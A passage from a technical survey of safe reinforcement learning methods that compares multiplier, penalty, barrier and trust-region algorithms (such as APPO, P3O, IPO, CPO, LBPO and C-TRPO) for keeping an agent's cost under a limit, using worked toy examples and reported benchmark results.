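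It is uncertain how far this carries over to harmful outputs. Liu and colleagues tested only length, and mention safety as a possible extension. An overlong answer during training only wastes some computing time, and its length is known exactly, whereas the harmfulness of an answer has to be estimated. Anyone who judged training only by its final result would miss the collapse in their run, because the model recovered and scored 37.2% at the end of training, the same as the model trained with the clipped cost.

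## Do extra penalties and barriers in the objective help?

PID control and ADRC change how the multiplier moves between policy updates. Other methods add a penalty that depends on cost to the objective that the policy maximises. The penalty can supplement a multiplier or replace it, and it can start before cost reaches the limit or only afterwards.

### A quadratic term in the violation

The augmented Lagrangian method keeps the multiplier λ and adds a quadratic penalty, (c/2)·g², where g = J_C − d and c is a chosen strength. The slope of this penalty is c·g, so the total weight on cost becomes λ + c·g. With λ = 0.5, c = 0.2 and a limit of 25, a cost of 30 gives a weight of 1.5 even before λ increases.

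Platt and Barr worked out the effect on the damping matrix, which becomes

A + c∇g∇gᵀ + c·g·∇²g.

The middle term is the same friction that a proportional term adds in PID control. When the cost return is above the limit, g is positive, so the last term removes friction in any direction in which the cost return curves downwards, and it removes more as the violation grows. Raising c strengthens both terms.

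Proportional control also produces this curvature term, although Stooke and colleagues count its absence as an advantage of the method. The term is inside A, which contains λ∇²g, because λ includes K_P·g under proportional control. If c = K_P, the two methods move the policy identically in this continuous model.

At the limit, g is zero and the troublesome term vanishes. A theorem that Platt and Barr cite then guarantees that some finite c makes the damping matrix positive definite at the solution, and therefore in a region around it. That region may not include an agent far above the limit. In Platt and Barr's decoding problem, the multiplier alone produced undamped oscillations, and any c from 0.02 to 2.0 damped them.

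### APPO

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined this idea with PPO. Their algorithm, APPO, uses a one-sided version of the penalty, which gives cost a weight of

max(0, λ + σg),

where σ is the penalty strength. With λ = 1, σ = 0.2 and a limit of 25, the weight is 0 at a cost of 20, 1 at 25 and 2 at 30. The penalty therefore starts a distance λ/σ below the limit, here 5. APPO also recalculates g from the surrogate while it trains on a batch, so the weight falls as the predicted cost falls. A PID multiplier stays fixed until the next batch.

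After each policy update, λ becomes max(0, λ + σg). Near the solution, the violation is approximately (λ* − λ)/σ, where λ* is the multiplier that holds cost at the limit. In the toy model, λ* is 1. If λ starts at 0 and σ is 0.2, a policy that adapts fully settles 5 above the limit. The next multiplier update adds 0.2 × 5 = 1, which brings λ to λ*. Real policies adapt only partly between multiplier updates, so the correction takes longer. APPO raises σ whenever its measure of violation exceeds 1/σ.

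Dai and colleagues tested eight tasks from three benchmarks. Among the methods that finished within the limit, APPO had the highest reward in six tasks, tied for the highest in one, and was slightly below PID in the other. In a task where a simulated ant runs under a speed limit, a plain multiplier, PID and FOCOPS all oscillated around the limit during training, while APPO settled close to it. Since a quadratic penalty and a proportional term have the same effect, APPO's lead over PID is probably due partly to the choice of gains, as well as to the penalty's adjustment within each batch.

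They also removed the multiplier and kept only the quadratic penalty. In the goal task for the simple robot, this version controlled cost less well when the limit differed from the one used for tuning. A quadratic penalty alone has zero slope at the limit, so it can balance the reward only when cost is above the limit.

### A multiplier network trained by regression

When every state has its own limit, a neural network has to supply the multipliers, and errors spread between similar states. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on multiplier networks, introduced ALaM, which adds a quadratic penalty in each state and changes how the network learns. For every sampled state x, ALaM first computes the value that the multiplier rule prescribes,

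target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

where F(x) is the predicted violation from that state and ρ is the penalty strength. It then trains the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and this target.

Under regression, an unwanted increase in a safe state near a hazard is an error that later steps can correct. The network also stops changing once it matches the targets. ALaM takes five small regression steps after every 200 policy steps. While violations remain large, it raises ρ by 1% at a time, up to a maximum of 5.

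In the eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, PID control and an APPO-style penalty only partly reduced the oscillations and often lowered the reward. ALaM had steadier training curves and fewer violations than a standard multiplier network. Its multipliers also made physical sense. At higher speeds, they were lower inside an obstacle, because the robot would leave it sooner, and higher around the obstacle, because the robot needed more room to brake.

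The convergence proof for ALaM assumes that the network can represent any multiplier function exactly, that reward is concave in the policy, and that cost is convex in it. The last two assumptions are unlikely to hold for a robot navigating around hazards, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

### A fixed penalty past the limit

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed the multiplier altogether. Their algorithm, P3O, maximises a clipped surrogate for

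J(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d),

where κ is a penalty weight. Below the limit the penalty is zero and P3O is ordinary PPO. Above the limit, cost has its full weight at once. No running total has to build up or unwind, so the cause of the multiplier's quarter-cycle delay is gone.

The weight κ must be at least λ*, or, with several constraints, at least the largest of their optimal multipliers. To see why, let π* be the best policy within the limit and write [g]₊ for max(0, g). Then for any policy π,

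J(π) − κ[g]₊ ≤ J(π) − λ*[g]₊ ≤ J(π) − λ*g ≤ J(π*).

The first step uses κ ≥ λ*, and the second uses [g]₊ ≥ g. The third holds if π* maximises the Lagrangian when the multiplier is λ*. No policy that breaks the limit can then score higher than π* on the penalised objective. If κ equals λ* exactly, a violating policy may tie with π*, so a somewhat larger κ is safer. The third step may fail for neural networks, because a solution to a non-convex problem need not maximise the Lagrangian.

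In the toy model, reward raises cost by 1 per update, and the penalty lowers it by κ whenever it is above 25. With κ = 0.5, cost rises forever. With κ = 2, it alternates between 24.5 and 25.5. With κ = 10, it drops from 25.5 to 16.5 and takes nine updates to climb back, so violations are rare and small, but the average cost is only 21. In P3O, the drop can be smaller because the penalty switches off during an update once the surrogate returns to the limit.

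A fixed weight must also be large enough for skills the agent has not yet learned. If κ is 1.5 and a new behaviour doubles the upward pressure to 2, cost keeps rising, whereas a learned multiplier would eventually rise to match the pressure. But a very large κ magnifies errors in the surrogate. Zhang, Shen and colleagues proved that the worst-case error in the objective grows in proportion to κ√δ, where δ is the KL divergence between the old and new policies. They recommend either raising κ gradually up to a ceiling or rescaling the advantages so that one value of κ suits many tasks. Some tuning may still be necessary. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses the rescaled version of P3O with a separate adjustable weight for each constraint.

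In the ant circle task with a cost limit of 50, P3O finished with a cost of 46 and a reward of 254, averaged over five seeds. CPO finished with a cost of 58 and a reward of 214, and PPO with a multiplier finished with a cost of 28 and a reward of 190. The curves for PPO with a multiplier fluctuated most. Other researchers' results on violations during training are mixed. P3O had far lower cost regret than TRPO with a multiplier in the earlier ant experiment with a speed limit, but it went well over the limit in the CRAX humanoid task. This could happen if the penalty weight suited the first task but was too small for the second.

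### A barrier before the limit

P3O's penalty is zero until the predicted cost exceeds the limit, whereas a barrier takes effect earlier. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) adds log(d − J_C)/t to PPO's objective, where t is a chosen constant. As the cost J_C approaches the limit d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The resulting weight on cost is 1/(t(d − J_C)), which the table shows for a limit of 25.

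| Cost | −log(25 − cost) | Weight on cost, t = 1 | Weight on cost, t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.2 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 15 | −2.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 20 | −1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 24.9 | 2.3 | 10 | 1 |
| 24.99 | 4.6 | 100 | 10 |

In the toy model, cost stops where the weight reaches 1, at a cost of 24 when t = 1 and 24.9 when t = 10. Like P3O, the barrier has no memory, so cost approaches this point without overshooting if it moves continuously.

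Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and a plain multiplier method, using ten seeds. In one task, a robot collects apples and should avoid bombs. When the limit was loosened to one bomb per episode, a random policy already met it, with a cost of about 0.8. CPO's cost rose to about 1 during training, while IPO's fell to about 0.25, and both methods earned about as much reward as their unconstrained versions. A barrier keeps pushing cost down even when the policy is already within the limit, which leaves more room for errors.

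### Starting above the limit

The barrier's logarithm is undefined when the cost is at or above the limit. In the stricter version of the bomb task, the limit was 0.1, so a random policy with a cost of 0.8 would start far above it. A pure barrier method then needs a separate recovery procedure to bring the cost below the limit first.

One response is to use a barrier that the policy can cross. *P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) replaces P3O's sharp corner with the softplus function, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βg)). Its slope, 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), rises smoothly from nearly 0 well below the limit to ½ at the limit and nearly 1 well above it. A penalty weight χ is meant to adapt as violations occur.

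*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the logarithm but replaces its steepest part with a straight line. The barrier is −(1/τ)·log(−g) until cost is within 1/τ² of the limit, and then continues with slope τ. The next table compares the resulting weights on cost, again with a limit of 25.

| Cost | IPO, t = 1 | Proactive method, τ = 2 | Softplus, β = 1, χ = 2 | P3O, κ = 2 |
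|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 24.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 26 | undefined | 2 | 1.46 | 2 |
| 30 | undefined | 2 | 1.99 | 2 |

The last three methods can all start from an unsafe policy, but none of them prevents violations early in training. P2BPO exceeded the limit in the first few epochs of its experiments. In a navigation task with separate limits for hazards and pillars, a robot trained with P3O exceeded the hazard limit at first. It seldom hit pillars until it learned to move faster, and it finished within both limits.

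### Noisy costs near the limit

A barrier's weight depends on the remaining distance to the limit, which is hardest to estimate when it is small. In the earlier example of a policy with occasional high-cost episodes, the true cost was 20 and a batch average was typically off by 7. With t = 1, an estimate of 13 gives IPO a weight of 0.08, an estimate of 24.9 gives a weight of 10, and an estimate of 27 gives no valid weight. Stooke and colleagues raise this sensitivity as a likely weakness of IPO.

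Exact estimates would not fully solve the problem, because policies change in discrete steps. With t = 10, the toy model's weight at a cost of 24.5 is only 0.2, so the next update raises cost by 0.8 to 25.3, past the barrier.

The straight line in the proactive method and the softplus function both limit how strongly a bad estimate can affect the policy. For estimates of 13 to 27, the proactive method's weight stays between 0.04 and 2. But a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. The proactive method's maximum weight is τ, so cost will keep rising if τ is below λ*, just as it does in P3O when κ is too small.

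The penalty weight in P2BPO can grow, but it is updated by the plain multiplier rule, which reintroduces a running total. In the toy model with an adaptive χ, the softplus function adds friction of β/2 near the limit, so a low β damps the swings poorly. Dey and colleagues saw similar swings in a humanoid running task at β = 1, where cost oscillated as it does with a multiplier. Cost fluctuated sharply near the limit at β = 100 and was steadiest at about β = 10.

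### Stopping short of the best allowed reward

A barrier also pushes the policy away from the limit when it is already safe, so the final policy may earn less reward than the limit allows. At IPO's solution, the weight on cost times the remaining distance to the limit is exactly 1/t. Liu and colleagues used this to bound the lost reward by m/t for m constraints. The toy model loses exactly 1/t, since each unit of cost there is worth one unit of reward. Raising t reduces the lost reward but makes the barrier steeper near the limit. Liu and colleagues found that a higher t gave more reward and more cost but slower convergence.

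The newer barriers have similar bounds, m·log(2)/β for P2BPO and m/τ for the proactive method. The proactive method also gives a bonus for exploring near the limit, which adds a term to its bound that does not shrink as τ grows. The bonus depends on the absolute value of an action's cost advantage, so an action that raises cost can receive as large a bonus as one that lowers it.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) avoids this loss with a method called C3PO, which penalises an update only if it uses more than a share w of the remaining distance to the limit. With w = 0.5 and a limit of 25, a policy at a cost of 15 can move to 20 without a penalty, then to 22.5, then to 23.75. The policy can get arbitrarily close to the limit, but only gradually. If cost is already above the limit, C3PO becomes P3O. The gradual approach may also improve the final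 reward, because a policy that reaches the limit too early can get stuck in a poor solution there. An augmented Lagrangian instead avoids the loss by changing λ until cost reaches the limit or λ reaches zero.

### Conflicting results

Yang and colleagues tested the proactive method in four running tasks with speed limits, using six seeds. It finished 3% to 6% below the cost limit in every task, with the highest reward of any method that met the limit. In two other tasks, where robots circled inside a boundary, its cost stayed below the limit throughout training. APPO finished within about 1% of the limit in all four running tasks and slightly exceeded it in one.

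They also state that the proactive method's cumulative violation is lower than a Lagrangian method's by an amount that grows without bound. This can't be true in general if violations mean cost regret, because a well-damped multiplier gives a finite total regret, and no method can improve on a finite total by an unlimited amount.

IPO did worse in later papers than in the paper that introduced it. It finished above the cost limit in one of eight tasks in Dai and colleagues' experiments, seven of eight in Dey and colleagues', and three of four in Yang and colleagues'. Dey and colleagues used the same settings for each algorithm in all tasks, which disadvantages IPO because its barrier strength depends on the scale of reward and cost.

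Other methods' results also varied. Dai et al. and Dey et al. both trained the simple Safety Gym robot to reach goals with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the final reward, then the final cost.

| Method | Dai and colleagues | Dey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplier | 16.2 / 22.2 | 15 / 20 |
| PID | 11.3 / 24.8 | 8.4 / 34 |
| APPO | 23.6 / 24.3 | 6.4 / 25 |
| P3O | 18.4 / 21.8 | 6.2 / 28 |
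| IPO | 19.9 / 23.9 | 22 / 37 |
| P2BPO | not tested | 12 / 27 |

APPO earned far more reward than the plain multiplier in its own paper, but less than half as much as the plain multiplier in Dey and colleagues' paper. The plain multiplier's results were nearly the same in both. Dey and colleagues used only three seeds, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference in APPO's results, so implementation and tuning probably matter a great deal.

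## Can each policy update be kept within the limit?

Some trust-region methods make the limit a condition of each update, instead of penalizing cost in the objective as multiplier and penalty methods do. They look for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the limit. If the predictions were exact and the first policy satisfied the constraint, every later policy would too.

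### CPO's update

CPO is the best-known method of this kind. Let Δ be the change in the policy's weights, u and v the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, and g = J_C − d, as before. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. From each batch of episodes, CPO estimates these quantities and solves

maximise uᵀΔ subject to g + vᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

With the straight-line and quadratic approximations described earlier, the solution has the form Δ = s·H⁻¹(u − λv), where s sets the length of the step and λ is the weight on cost. With a single constraint, a formula gives both s and λ. A line search then shortens the step if the surrogate cost or the KL divergence is too high.

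Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region would bring the predicted cost back under it. CPO then takes a recovery step, the step that lowers predicted cost the most:

Δ = −√(2δ/(vᵀH⁻¹v)) · H⁻¹v.

Suppose a policy has two weights, x and y. Raising x by 1 adds 1 to the cost and 0.8 to the reward, while raising y by 1 adds 0.6 to the reward and nothing to the cost. The trust region is a circle of radius 5 and the cost limit is 25.

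| Current cost | Step (x, y) | New cost | Change in reward | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (4, 3) | 19 | +5 | 0 |
| 23 | (2, 4.6) | 25 | +4.3 | 0.54 |
| 25 | (0, 5) | 25 | +3 | 0.8 |
| 28 | (−3, 4) | 25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 32 | (−5, 0) | 27 | −4 | recovery step |

CPO recalculates λ at every update. Achiam and colleagues compared this with fixed penalties in a task where a simulated ant runs in a circle. CPO found a workable weight by itself, but with a fixed penalty of 1 the ant incurred very high costs, and with a fixed penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

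### Improving first and projecting back

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update in two. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step, Δ_r, that ignores cost. It then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit:

Δ = Δ_r − max(0, (g + vᵀΔ_r)/(vᵀM⁻¹v)) · M⁻¹v.

The matrix M defines "nearest". It is H if distance means KL divergence, and the identity matrix if it means ordinary distance between weights.

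In the two-weight example, PCPO's reward step is always (4, 3). At a cost of 23, the projection cuts it to (2, 3), which gains 3.4 in reward, compared with 4.3 for CPO. The projection shortens the step in x but doesn't use the room this leaves to move further in y.

PCPO has the advantage of needing no separate recovery step. At a cost of 32, its step is (−7, 3), which lowers the predicted cost to 25 in one update, whereas CPO would reach only 27. But that step has a length of 7.6, well outside the trust region, where the surrogate is less reliable. So PCPO's worst-case bound matches CPO's when the current policy is safe, but grows with the violation when it isn't. In this example, where the cost exceeds the limit by 7, the bound is about 1.7 times as large.

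Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four tasks, two with simulated robots and two in traffic management. They report more than 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. The gain in reward may not carry over to other tasks. When Milosevic and colleagues trained a simulated ant under a speed limit, PCPO had a lower cost regret than CPO (251 compared with 1,324) but also earned less reward (1,710 compared with 3,107).

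### Why both still cross the limit

In the two-weight example, the cost constraint has no effect until cost passes 21. Below that, CPO and PCPO both increase cost towards the limit as fast as TRPO would. They then target the limit exactly, so any error that makes cost higher than intended causes a violation. After a violation, they target the limit again, so the next error can push cost back over it.

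Besides noisy estimates, Milosevic and colleagues blame CPO's oscillation and overshoot on the constraint having no effect until the policy is near the limit.

Achiam and colleagues expected errors, so they added a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. They trained a model to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added that probability to the cost. The agent therefore incurs some cost for approaching an unsafe state as well as for being in one. The added probability also smooths a cost that is usually 0 and occasionally 1.

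"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared runs with and without cost shaping and found that shaping almost completely made up for CPO's already small errors. For most tasks, the paper's main learning curves show the shaped cost, which is higher than the true cost, so a curve at the limit represents a policy whose true cost is below it.

### BACKTRACK: recovery without a constrained update

Sikchi and colleagues suspected that CPO's results come mostly from its recovery steps and little from its constrained update. To test this, they built a deliberately crude algorithm called BACKTRACK. If the latest policy is safe, BACKTRACK maximises reward within a trust region and ignores cost. If the policy is unsafe, it minimises cost and ignores reward.

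If predictions were exact, CPO would never exceed the limit in the two-weight example, but BACKTRACK would do so regularly. BACKTRACK raises cost by 4 whenever cost is at or below 25 and lowers it by 5 otherwise, so it settles into a repeating cycle of nine updates, four of which exceed the limit.

Sikchi and colleagues trained each method for 20 million steps on 12 Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the share of unsafe policies during training. "Point" is the simple robot, and level 2 has more obstacles than level 1.

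| Task | PPO with a multiplier | CPO | BACKTRACK | LBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| PointPush1 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| PointPush2 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| CarPush1 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| CarPush2 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

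The other four tasks used a four-legged robot. CPO and LBPO had no unsafe policies on these tasks and BACKTRACK had few, but all three methods earned less than a tenth of plain PPO's reward, so these results are weak evidence of how safe the methods are when they do learn a task.

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that recovery is enough to explain CPO's behaviour. They counted recovery steps over the first 400 updates and found that CPO often took about as many as BACKTRACK did.

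The table only partly supports them. CPO had fewer unsafe policies than BACKTRACK in seven of the eight tasks, and in CarGoal2 and CarPush2 the gap was about 30 percentage points. On average, 55% of CPO's policies were unsafe, compared with 68% of BACKTRACK's. So the constrained update probably helps, though far less than it would with exact predictions. It also seems to lower reward, since BACKTRACK's final policies averaged 45% of plain PPO's reward across these tasks and CPO's averaged 21%.

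CPO's violation rate of 55% is no better than the 53% for PPO with a plain multiplier, which is a poor result for an algorithm designed to keep every iterate close to the limit. However, the rate doesn't measure the size of violations, so CPO's may still have been small.

### LBPO's allowance for every state

Sikchi and colleagues' method, LBPO, was unsafe in only 6% of iterates on average. It builds on a Lyapunov function, which control theory uses to prove that a system stays within bounds. Here the function, F(s), is an upper bound on future cost from state s. Its value at the start of the episode must be at most d. In every state, the immediate cost plus the discounted expected value of F at the next state must not exceed F(s). Any policy that meets these conditions has a cost return of at most d.

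A simple way to construct F is to take the current policy's expected future cost and add a constant allowance for each remaining step. The largest allowance that keeps the starting value within the limit is

ε = (1 − γ)(d − J_C).

The new policy is then safe if, in every state, its action raises expected future cost by no more than ε:

Q_C(s, new action) − Q_C(s, old action) ≤ ε.

With γ = 0.99, a discounted limit of 25 and a current cost return of 15, the per-step allowance ε is 0.1. Even if the agent used the full allowance at every step, the discounted total would be 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, which equals the difference between the limit and the current cost return.

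Because the condition applies in every state, it doesn't matter which states the new policy visits. That removes the error that lets CPO's surrogate underestimate cost, at least when Q_C is exact. But the condition is extremely restrictive. In the earlier junction example, the robot has a cost return of 1, a limit of 5 and 1,000 steps per episode, so the allowance without discounting is 0.004 per step. Driving fast in the passage adds 100 to the cost, so one update could raise the probability of doing so from 0.1 to at most 0.10004.

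LBPO turns the condition into a barrier, −β·log(ε − [Q_C(s, new action) − Q_C(s, old action)]), averaged over the states in the batch. It computes the gradient at the current policy, where the two actions are the same and the difference is zero. The weight on cost is then

β/ε = β/((1 − γ)(d − J_C)),

which is exactly the weight in IPO's barrier, with t = (1 − γ)/β. For γ = 0.99 and β = 0.005, the value used in most of the tasks, t is 2. The weight is 0.05 at a cost of 15 and 0.5 at a cost of 24. So LBPO moves in the same direction as an ordinary logarithmic barrier would. The condition on individual states enters only afterwards, when a line search shortens the step. LBPO's results are therefore better evidence for combining a barrier with a trust region than for the Lyapunov argument.

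### Was the comparison fair?

A barrier of this kind needs a safe policy to start from. Sikchi and colleagues gave the same one to all the safety methods, so LBPO had no head start over the others. They trained this policy only to minimise cost, and the results leave out any violations during that stage. They acknowledge that a real system would need another source for its initial policy, such as a simple hand-written controller. In PointGoal2, even training on cost alone didn't produce a safe policy, which probably explains LBPO's 34% there.

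The amount of randomness in the agents' actions did differ. LBPO added a small, fixed amount of noise to each action, while CPO and PPO learned how much to add. If the learned noise was larger, some of CPO's violations may have come from more erratic behaviour.

Low noise alone can't explain why only 6% of LBPO's policies were unsafe, because the figure for BACKTRACK was 68% with the same trust region and, as far as the description shows, the same fixed noise. The difference in noise does weaken the comparison between CPO and BACKTRACK, because it could have made CPO's update look worse than it is.

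Sikchi and colleagues also chose β from four values, used a higher one in three tasks, and averaged results over only three seeds. Neither point seems likely to explain such a large gap. LBPO was safer without earning less reward than CPO. It averaged 38% of plain PPO's reward in the eight tasks, nearly twice CPO's share.

### C-TRPO's safe trust region

Milosevic and colleagues made the limit part of the trust region itself. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, measures the distance between two policies by

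D = KL + β·D_φ,

where D_φ depends on the margin m = d − J_C, the room left under the limit. It is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a curved function φ and its tangent line. With φ(m) = m·log(m), the choice in their experiments, moving from a margin of m to a margin of m′ has

D_φ = m·log(m/m′) − m + m′.

This grows without bound as m′ approaches zero. Any policy at the limit is then infinitely far away, so a trust region of any finite size contains only safe policies.

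C-TRPO cannot compute this distance, because m′ depends on the true cost of a policy that hasn't yet run. It uses the surrogate's predicted rise in cost, A, and swaps the roles of the old and new policies:

D̄_φ = A − (m − A)·log(m/(m − A)).

This version no longer becomes infinite at the limit. When A = m, its value is just m, and the algorithm sets it to infinity only for policies predicted to be beyond the limit. For small steps the two versions agree, and both are close to A²/(2m). The practical trust region is therefore

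½ΔᵀHΔ + β(vᵀΔ)²/(2m) ≤ δ.

The second term narrows the region in the direction that changes cost, and narrows it more as the margin shrinks. In the two-weight example at a cost of 15, with δ = 0.01 and β = 1, CPO's step was (4, 3), while C-TRPO's is about (0.05, 5). C-TRPO's step raises cost by only 0.05 and reward by 3, compared with 5 for CPO, because it mostly changes the weight that doesn't affect cost.

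The barrier's strength depends on the units of cost. If the same example uses average cost per step over 1,000 steps, the margin is 0.01 instead of 10, and C-TRPO's step raises the episode's cost by 3.7, nearly as much as CPO's. Milosevic and colleagues recommend β = 1, but that value doesn't carry over directly to a problem with costs on another scale. Using φ(m) = −log(m) would avoid this, because the barrier would then depend only on the ratio of the two margins, but they preferred m·log(m) because it performed better in their experiments.

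### What the proof covers

Milosevic and colleagues analysed an idealised version of C-TRPO with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. They proved that a policy that starts within the limit stays within it and converges to the highest reward the limit allows. Adding a barrier to the objective generally doesn't achieve that reward. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions and a parameterisation that can represent every policy.

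As cost nears the limit, the maximum rate at which it can rise falls in proportion to the remaining margin, so the margin shrinks no faster than exponentially and cost never reaches the limit.

The practical algorithm does not slow down in the same way, because it rescales each step to fill the trust region. If reward can increase only when cost does, each update can raise cost by about √(2δm/β). At the settings above, that is 0.7 when cost is 0 and 0.14 when the margin m is 1. Cost would rise from 0 to the limit of 25 in about 70 updates and then stay at the limit, where noise can push it over.

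Errors in the estimated margin should still do less harm than in CPO. If the true margin is 1 but a lucky batch gives an estimate of 8, C-TRPO allows a predicted cost rise of 0.4, while CPO would take its full step of 4.

A barrier built on predicted cost doesn't protect against errors in the prediction. The worst-case rise in cost doesn't necessarily fall to zero as β increases, although Milosevic and colleagues suggest it does. A larger β blocks steps that the surrogate predicts will change cost, but the policy can still use the whole trust region on steps that the surrogate wrongly predicts will leave cost unchanged. In the two-weight example at a cost of 15, the extra term reduces the bound on the surrogate's error by less than 1%. C-TRPO's benefit comes from approaching the limit more slowly.

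### Recovering to well below the limit

When the estimated cost exceeds the limit, C-TRPO takes recovery steps like CPO's, but it continues until cost falls to a chosen fraction of the limit (80% in the experiments) instead of stopping at the limit itself. With a limit of 25, recovery starts above 25 and ends at 20.

Using different points to switch a rule on and off is called hysteresis. A thermostat uses it to avoid switching a heater on and off every few seconds. Milosevic and colleagues added it because policies that started out unsafe could get stuck at the limit. Hysteresis also gives later updates some room for error.

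The hysteresis rule could also be used with CPO, so both algorithms were tested with and without it, on eight tasks with five seeds each. Hysteresis made both algorithms safer but slightly reduced C-TRPO's reward. C-TRPO without hysteresis had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the modified trust region helps on its own.

In the ant task, reward fell only when β exceeded 1. Milosevic and colleagues attribute the drop partly to noise in the estimates of D̄_φ, which are less precise than estimates of the KL divergence.

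The improvement may not extend to every kind of task. *CSPO* retested C-TRPO with a cost limit of 25. In five tasks with speed limits, C-TRPO's cost at the end of training was between 15 and 23. In three of the four navigation tasks it was between 28 and 35, no better than CPO's. C-TRPO depends heavily on a critic's cost predictions, and the sudden, irregular costs of navigation hazards are probably harder to predict than the costs of speeding.

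### Blending recovery with reward

A recovery step that ignores reward can teach the agent to stay away from a place instead of behaving safely in it. At the junction, the fastest way to cut cost might be to stop turning into the passage, even if the robot could learn to drive through it slowly. *SB-TRPO* proves that this can permanently limit reward when the cost limit is zero. In its example, the agent must enter a second state to earn the reward, and then choose the safe action there. If the initial policy sometimes makes a mistake in that state, CPO never increases the probability of entering it.

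SB-TRPO is meant for such zero-cost problems and has no separate recovery phase. Every update must achieve a fixed share (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. The rest of the step can go towards reward. In practice, SB-TRPO computes the best reward step and the best cost step separately and mixes them, using as little of the cost step as the requirement allows.

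In the two-weight example, the reward step raises cost by 4 and the cost step lowers it by 5. SB-TRPO must lower cost by 3.75, so the mixture contains 86% of the cost step and 14% of the reward step. The resulting step, about (−3.75, 0.4), loses 2.75 in reward, whereas a pure recovery step loses 4. The mixture leaves much of the trust region unused, and the best step with the same cost reduction would lose only about 1 in reward.

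With exact costs and finitely many states and actions, the ideal version of this update never raises cost and converges to the lowest achievable cost. The practical version is guaranteed to reduce cost only if the steps are small enough.

The experiments report costs only for the finished policies, so they don't show whether spikes became smaller during training. SB-TRPO's finished policies were better at the task but not always safer. In the level-2 goal task with the simple robot, SB-TRPO finished with a reward of 2.4 and a cost of 18, compared with −1.5 and 9.3 for CPO and −2.5 and 8.7 for C-TRPO.

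During training on a task where a car drives in circles, CPO's and C-TRPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, while SB-TRPO's were mostly 60 to 70 degrees from it. This suggests that CPO and C-TRPO spent much of their time in recovery, which helps explain CPO's low reward.

### Matching the correction to the slope

*CSPO* keeps a learned multiplier and changes how strongly the policy responds once its cost exceeds the limit. Suppose cost is 10 over the limit. If cost falls by 2 for each unit of movement in the policy's weights, the limit is 5 units away, while at 20 per unit it is half a unit away. In general, the shortest distance to the limit is the violation divided by the slope, g/‖∇g‖.

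An ordinary quadratic penalty gets this backwards. Its push is proportional to g·‖∇g‖, so it is ten times as strong on the steeper slope, where the required step is ten times shorter. CSPO divides the quadratic penalty by the squared slope, which gives cost a total weight of

λ + α·[g]₊/‖∇g‖².

On its own, the extra term would produce a step that removes a share α of the violation, regardless of the slope. The term drops to zero once the predicted cost is back within the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The algorithm measures the slope once per batch, then smooths and caps the scaling factor, because a slope close to zero would otherwise produce a very large correction.

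CSPO can shorten violations, but it can't stop the policy from crossing the limit in the first place, because its correction is zero until the predicted cost is too high. In nine tasks with a cost limit of 25, it finished below the limit every time.

In three running tasks, CSPO's violations lasted 2.3 to 4.2 epochs on average where the slope was shallow and 5.3 to 7.5 where it was steep. *CSPO* describes the slower recovery on steep slopes as deliberate, to avoid overshooting and preserve reward. Even these longer times are near the bottom of the range given earlier for PPO with a plain multiplier (5 to 26 epochs), though that range covers more tasks.

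The share α was 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, so the designer still had to choose it for each kind of task. In the simple robot's goal task, a larger α brought cost down faster but temporarily lowered the reward. An alternative rule sets α to the violation divided by the limit, up to a maximum of 1. With a limit of 25, a cost of 30 gives an α of 0.2, and a cost of 50 or more gives the full correction.

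## How does exploration cause violations, and what reduces them?

The methods described so far change how an algorithm uses its data. Collecting the data also incurs cost, because an agent has to try actions before it can learn what they lead to. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that an agent that starts with a random policy and no knowledge of its environment has to violate the constraints many times before it learns not to.

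### Random actions

Most policies add randomness to their actions so that the agent can discover better ones. Suppose a robot should stay under 1 metre per second. Its policy sets a speed of 0.9, but normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the speed at every step. The robot then breaks the limit in 16% of steps. If each violation has a cost of 1, an episode of 1,000 steps has an average cost of about 159. Halving the noise cuts this to about 23, and removing it cuts the cost to zero. An evaluation without noise would therefore show no violations, even though training episodes have an average cost of about 159.

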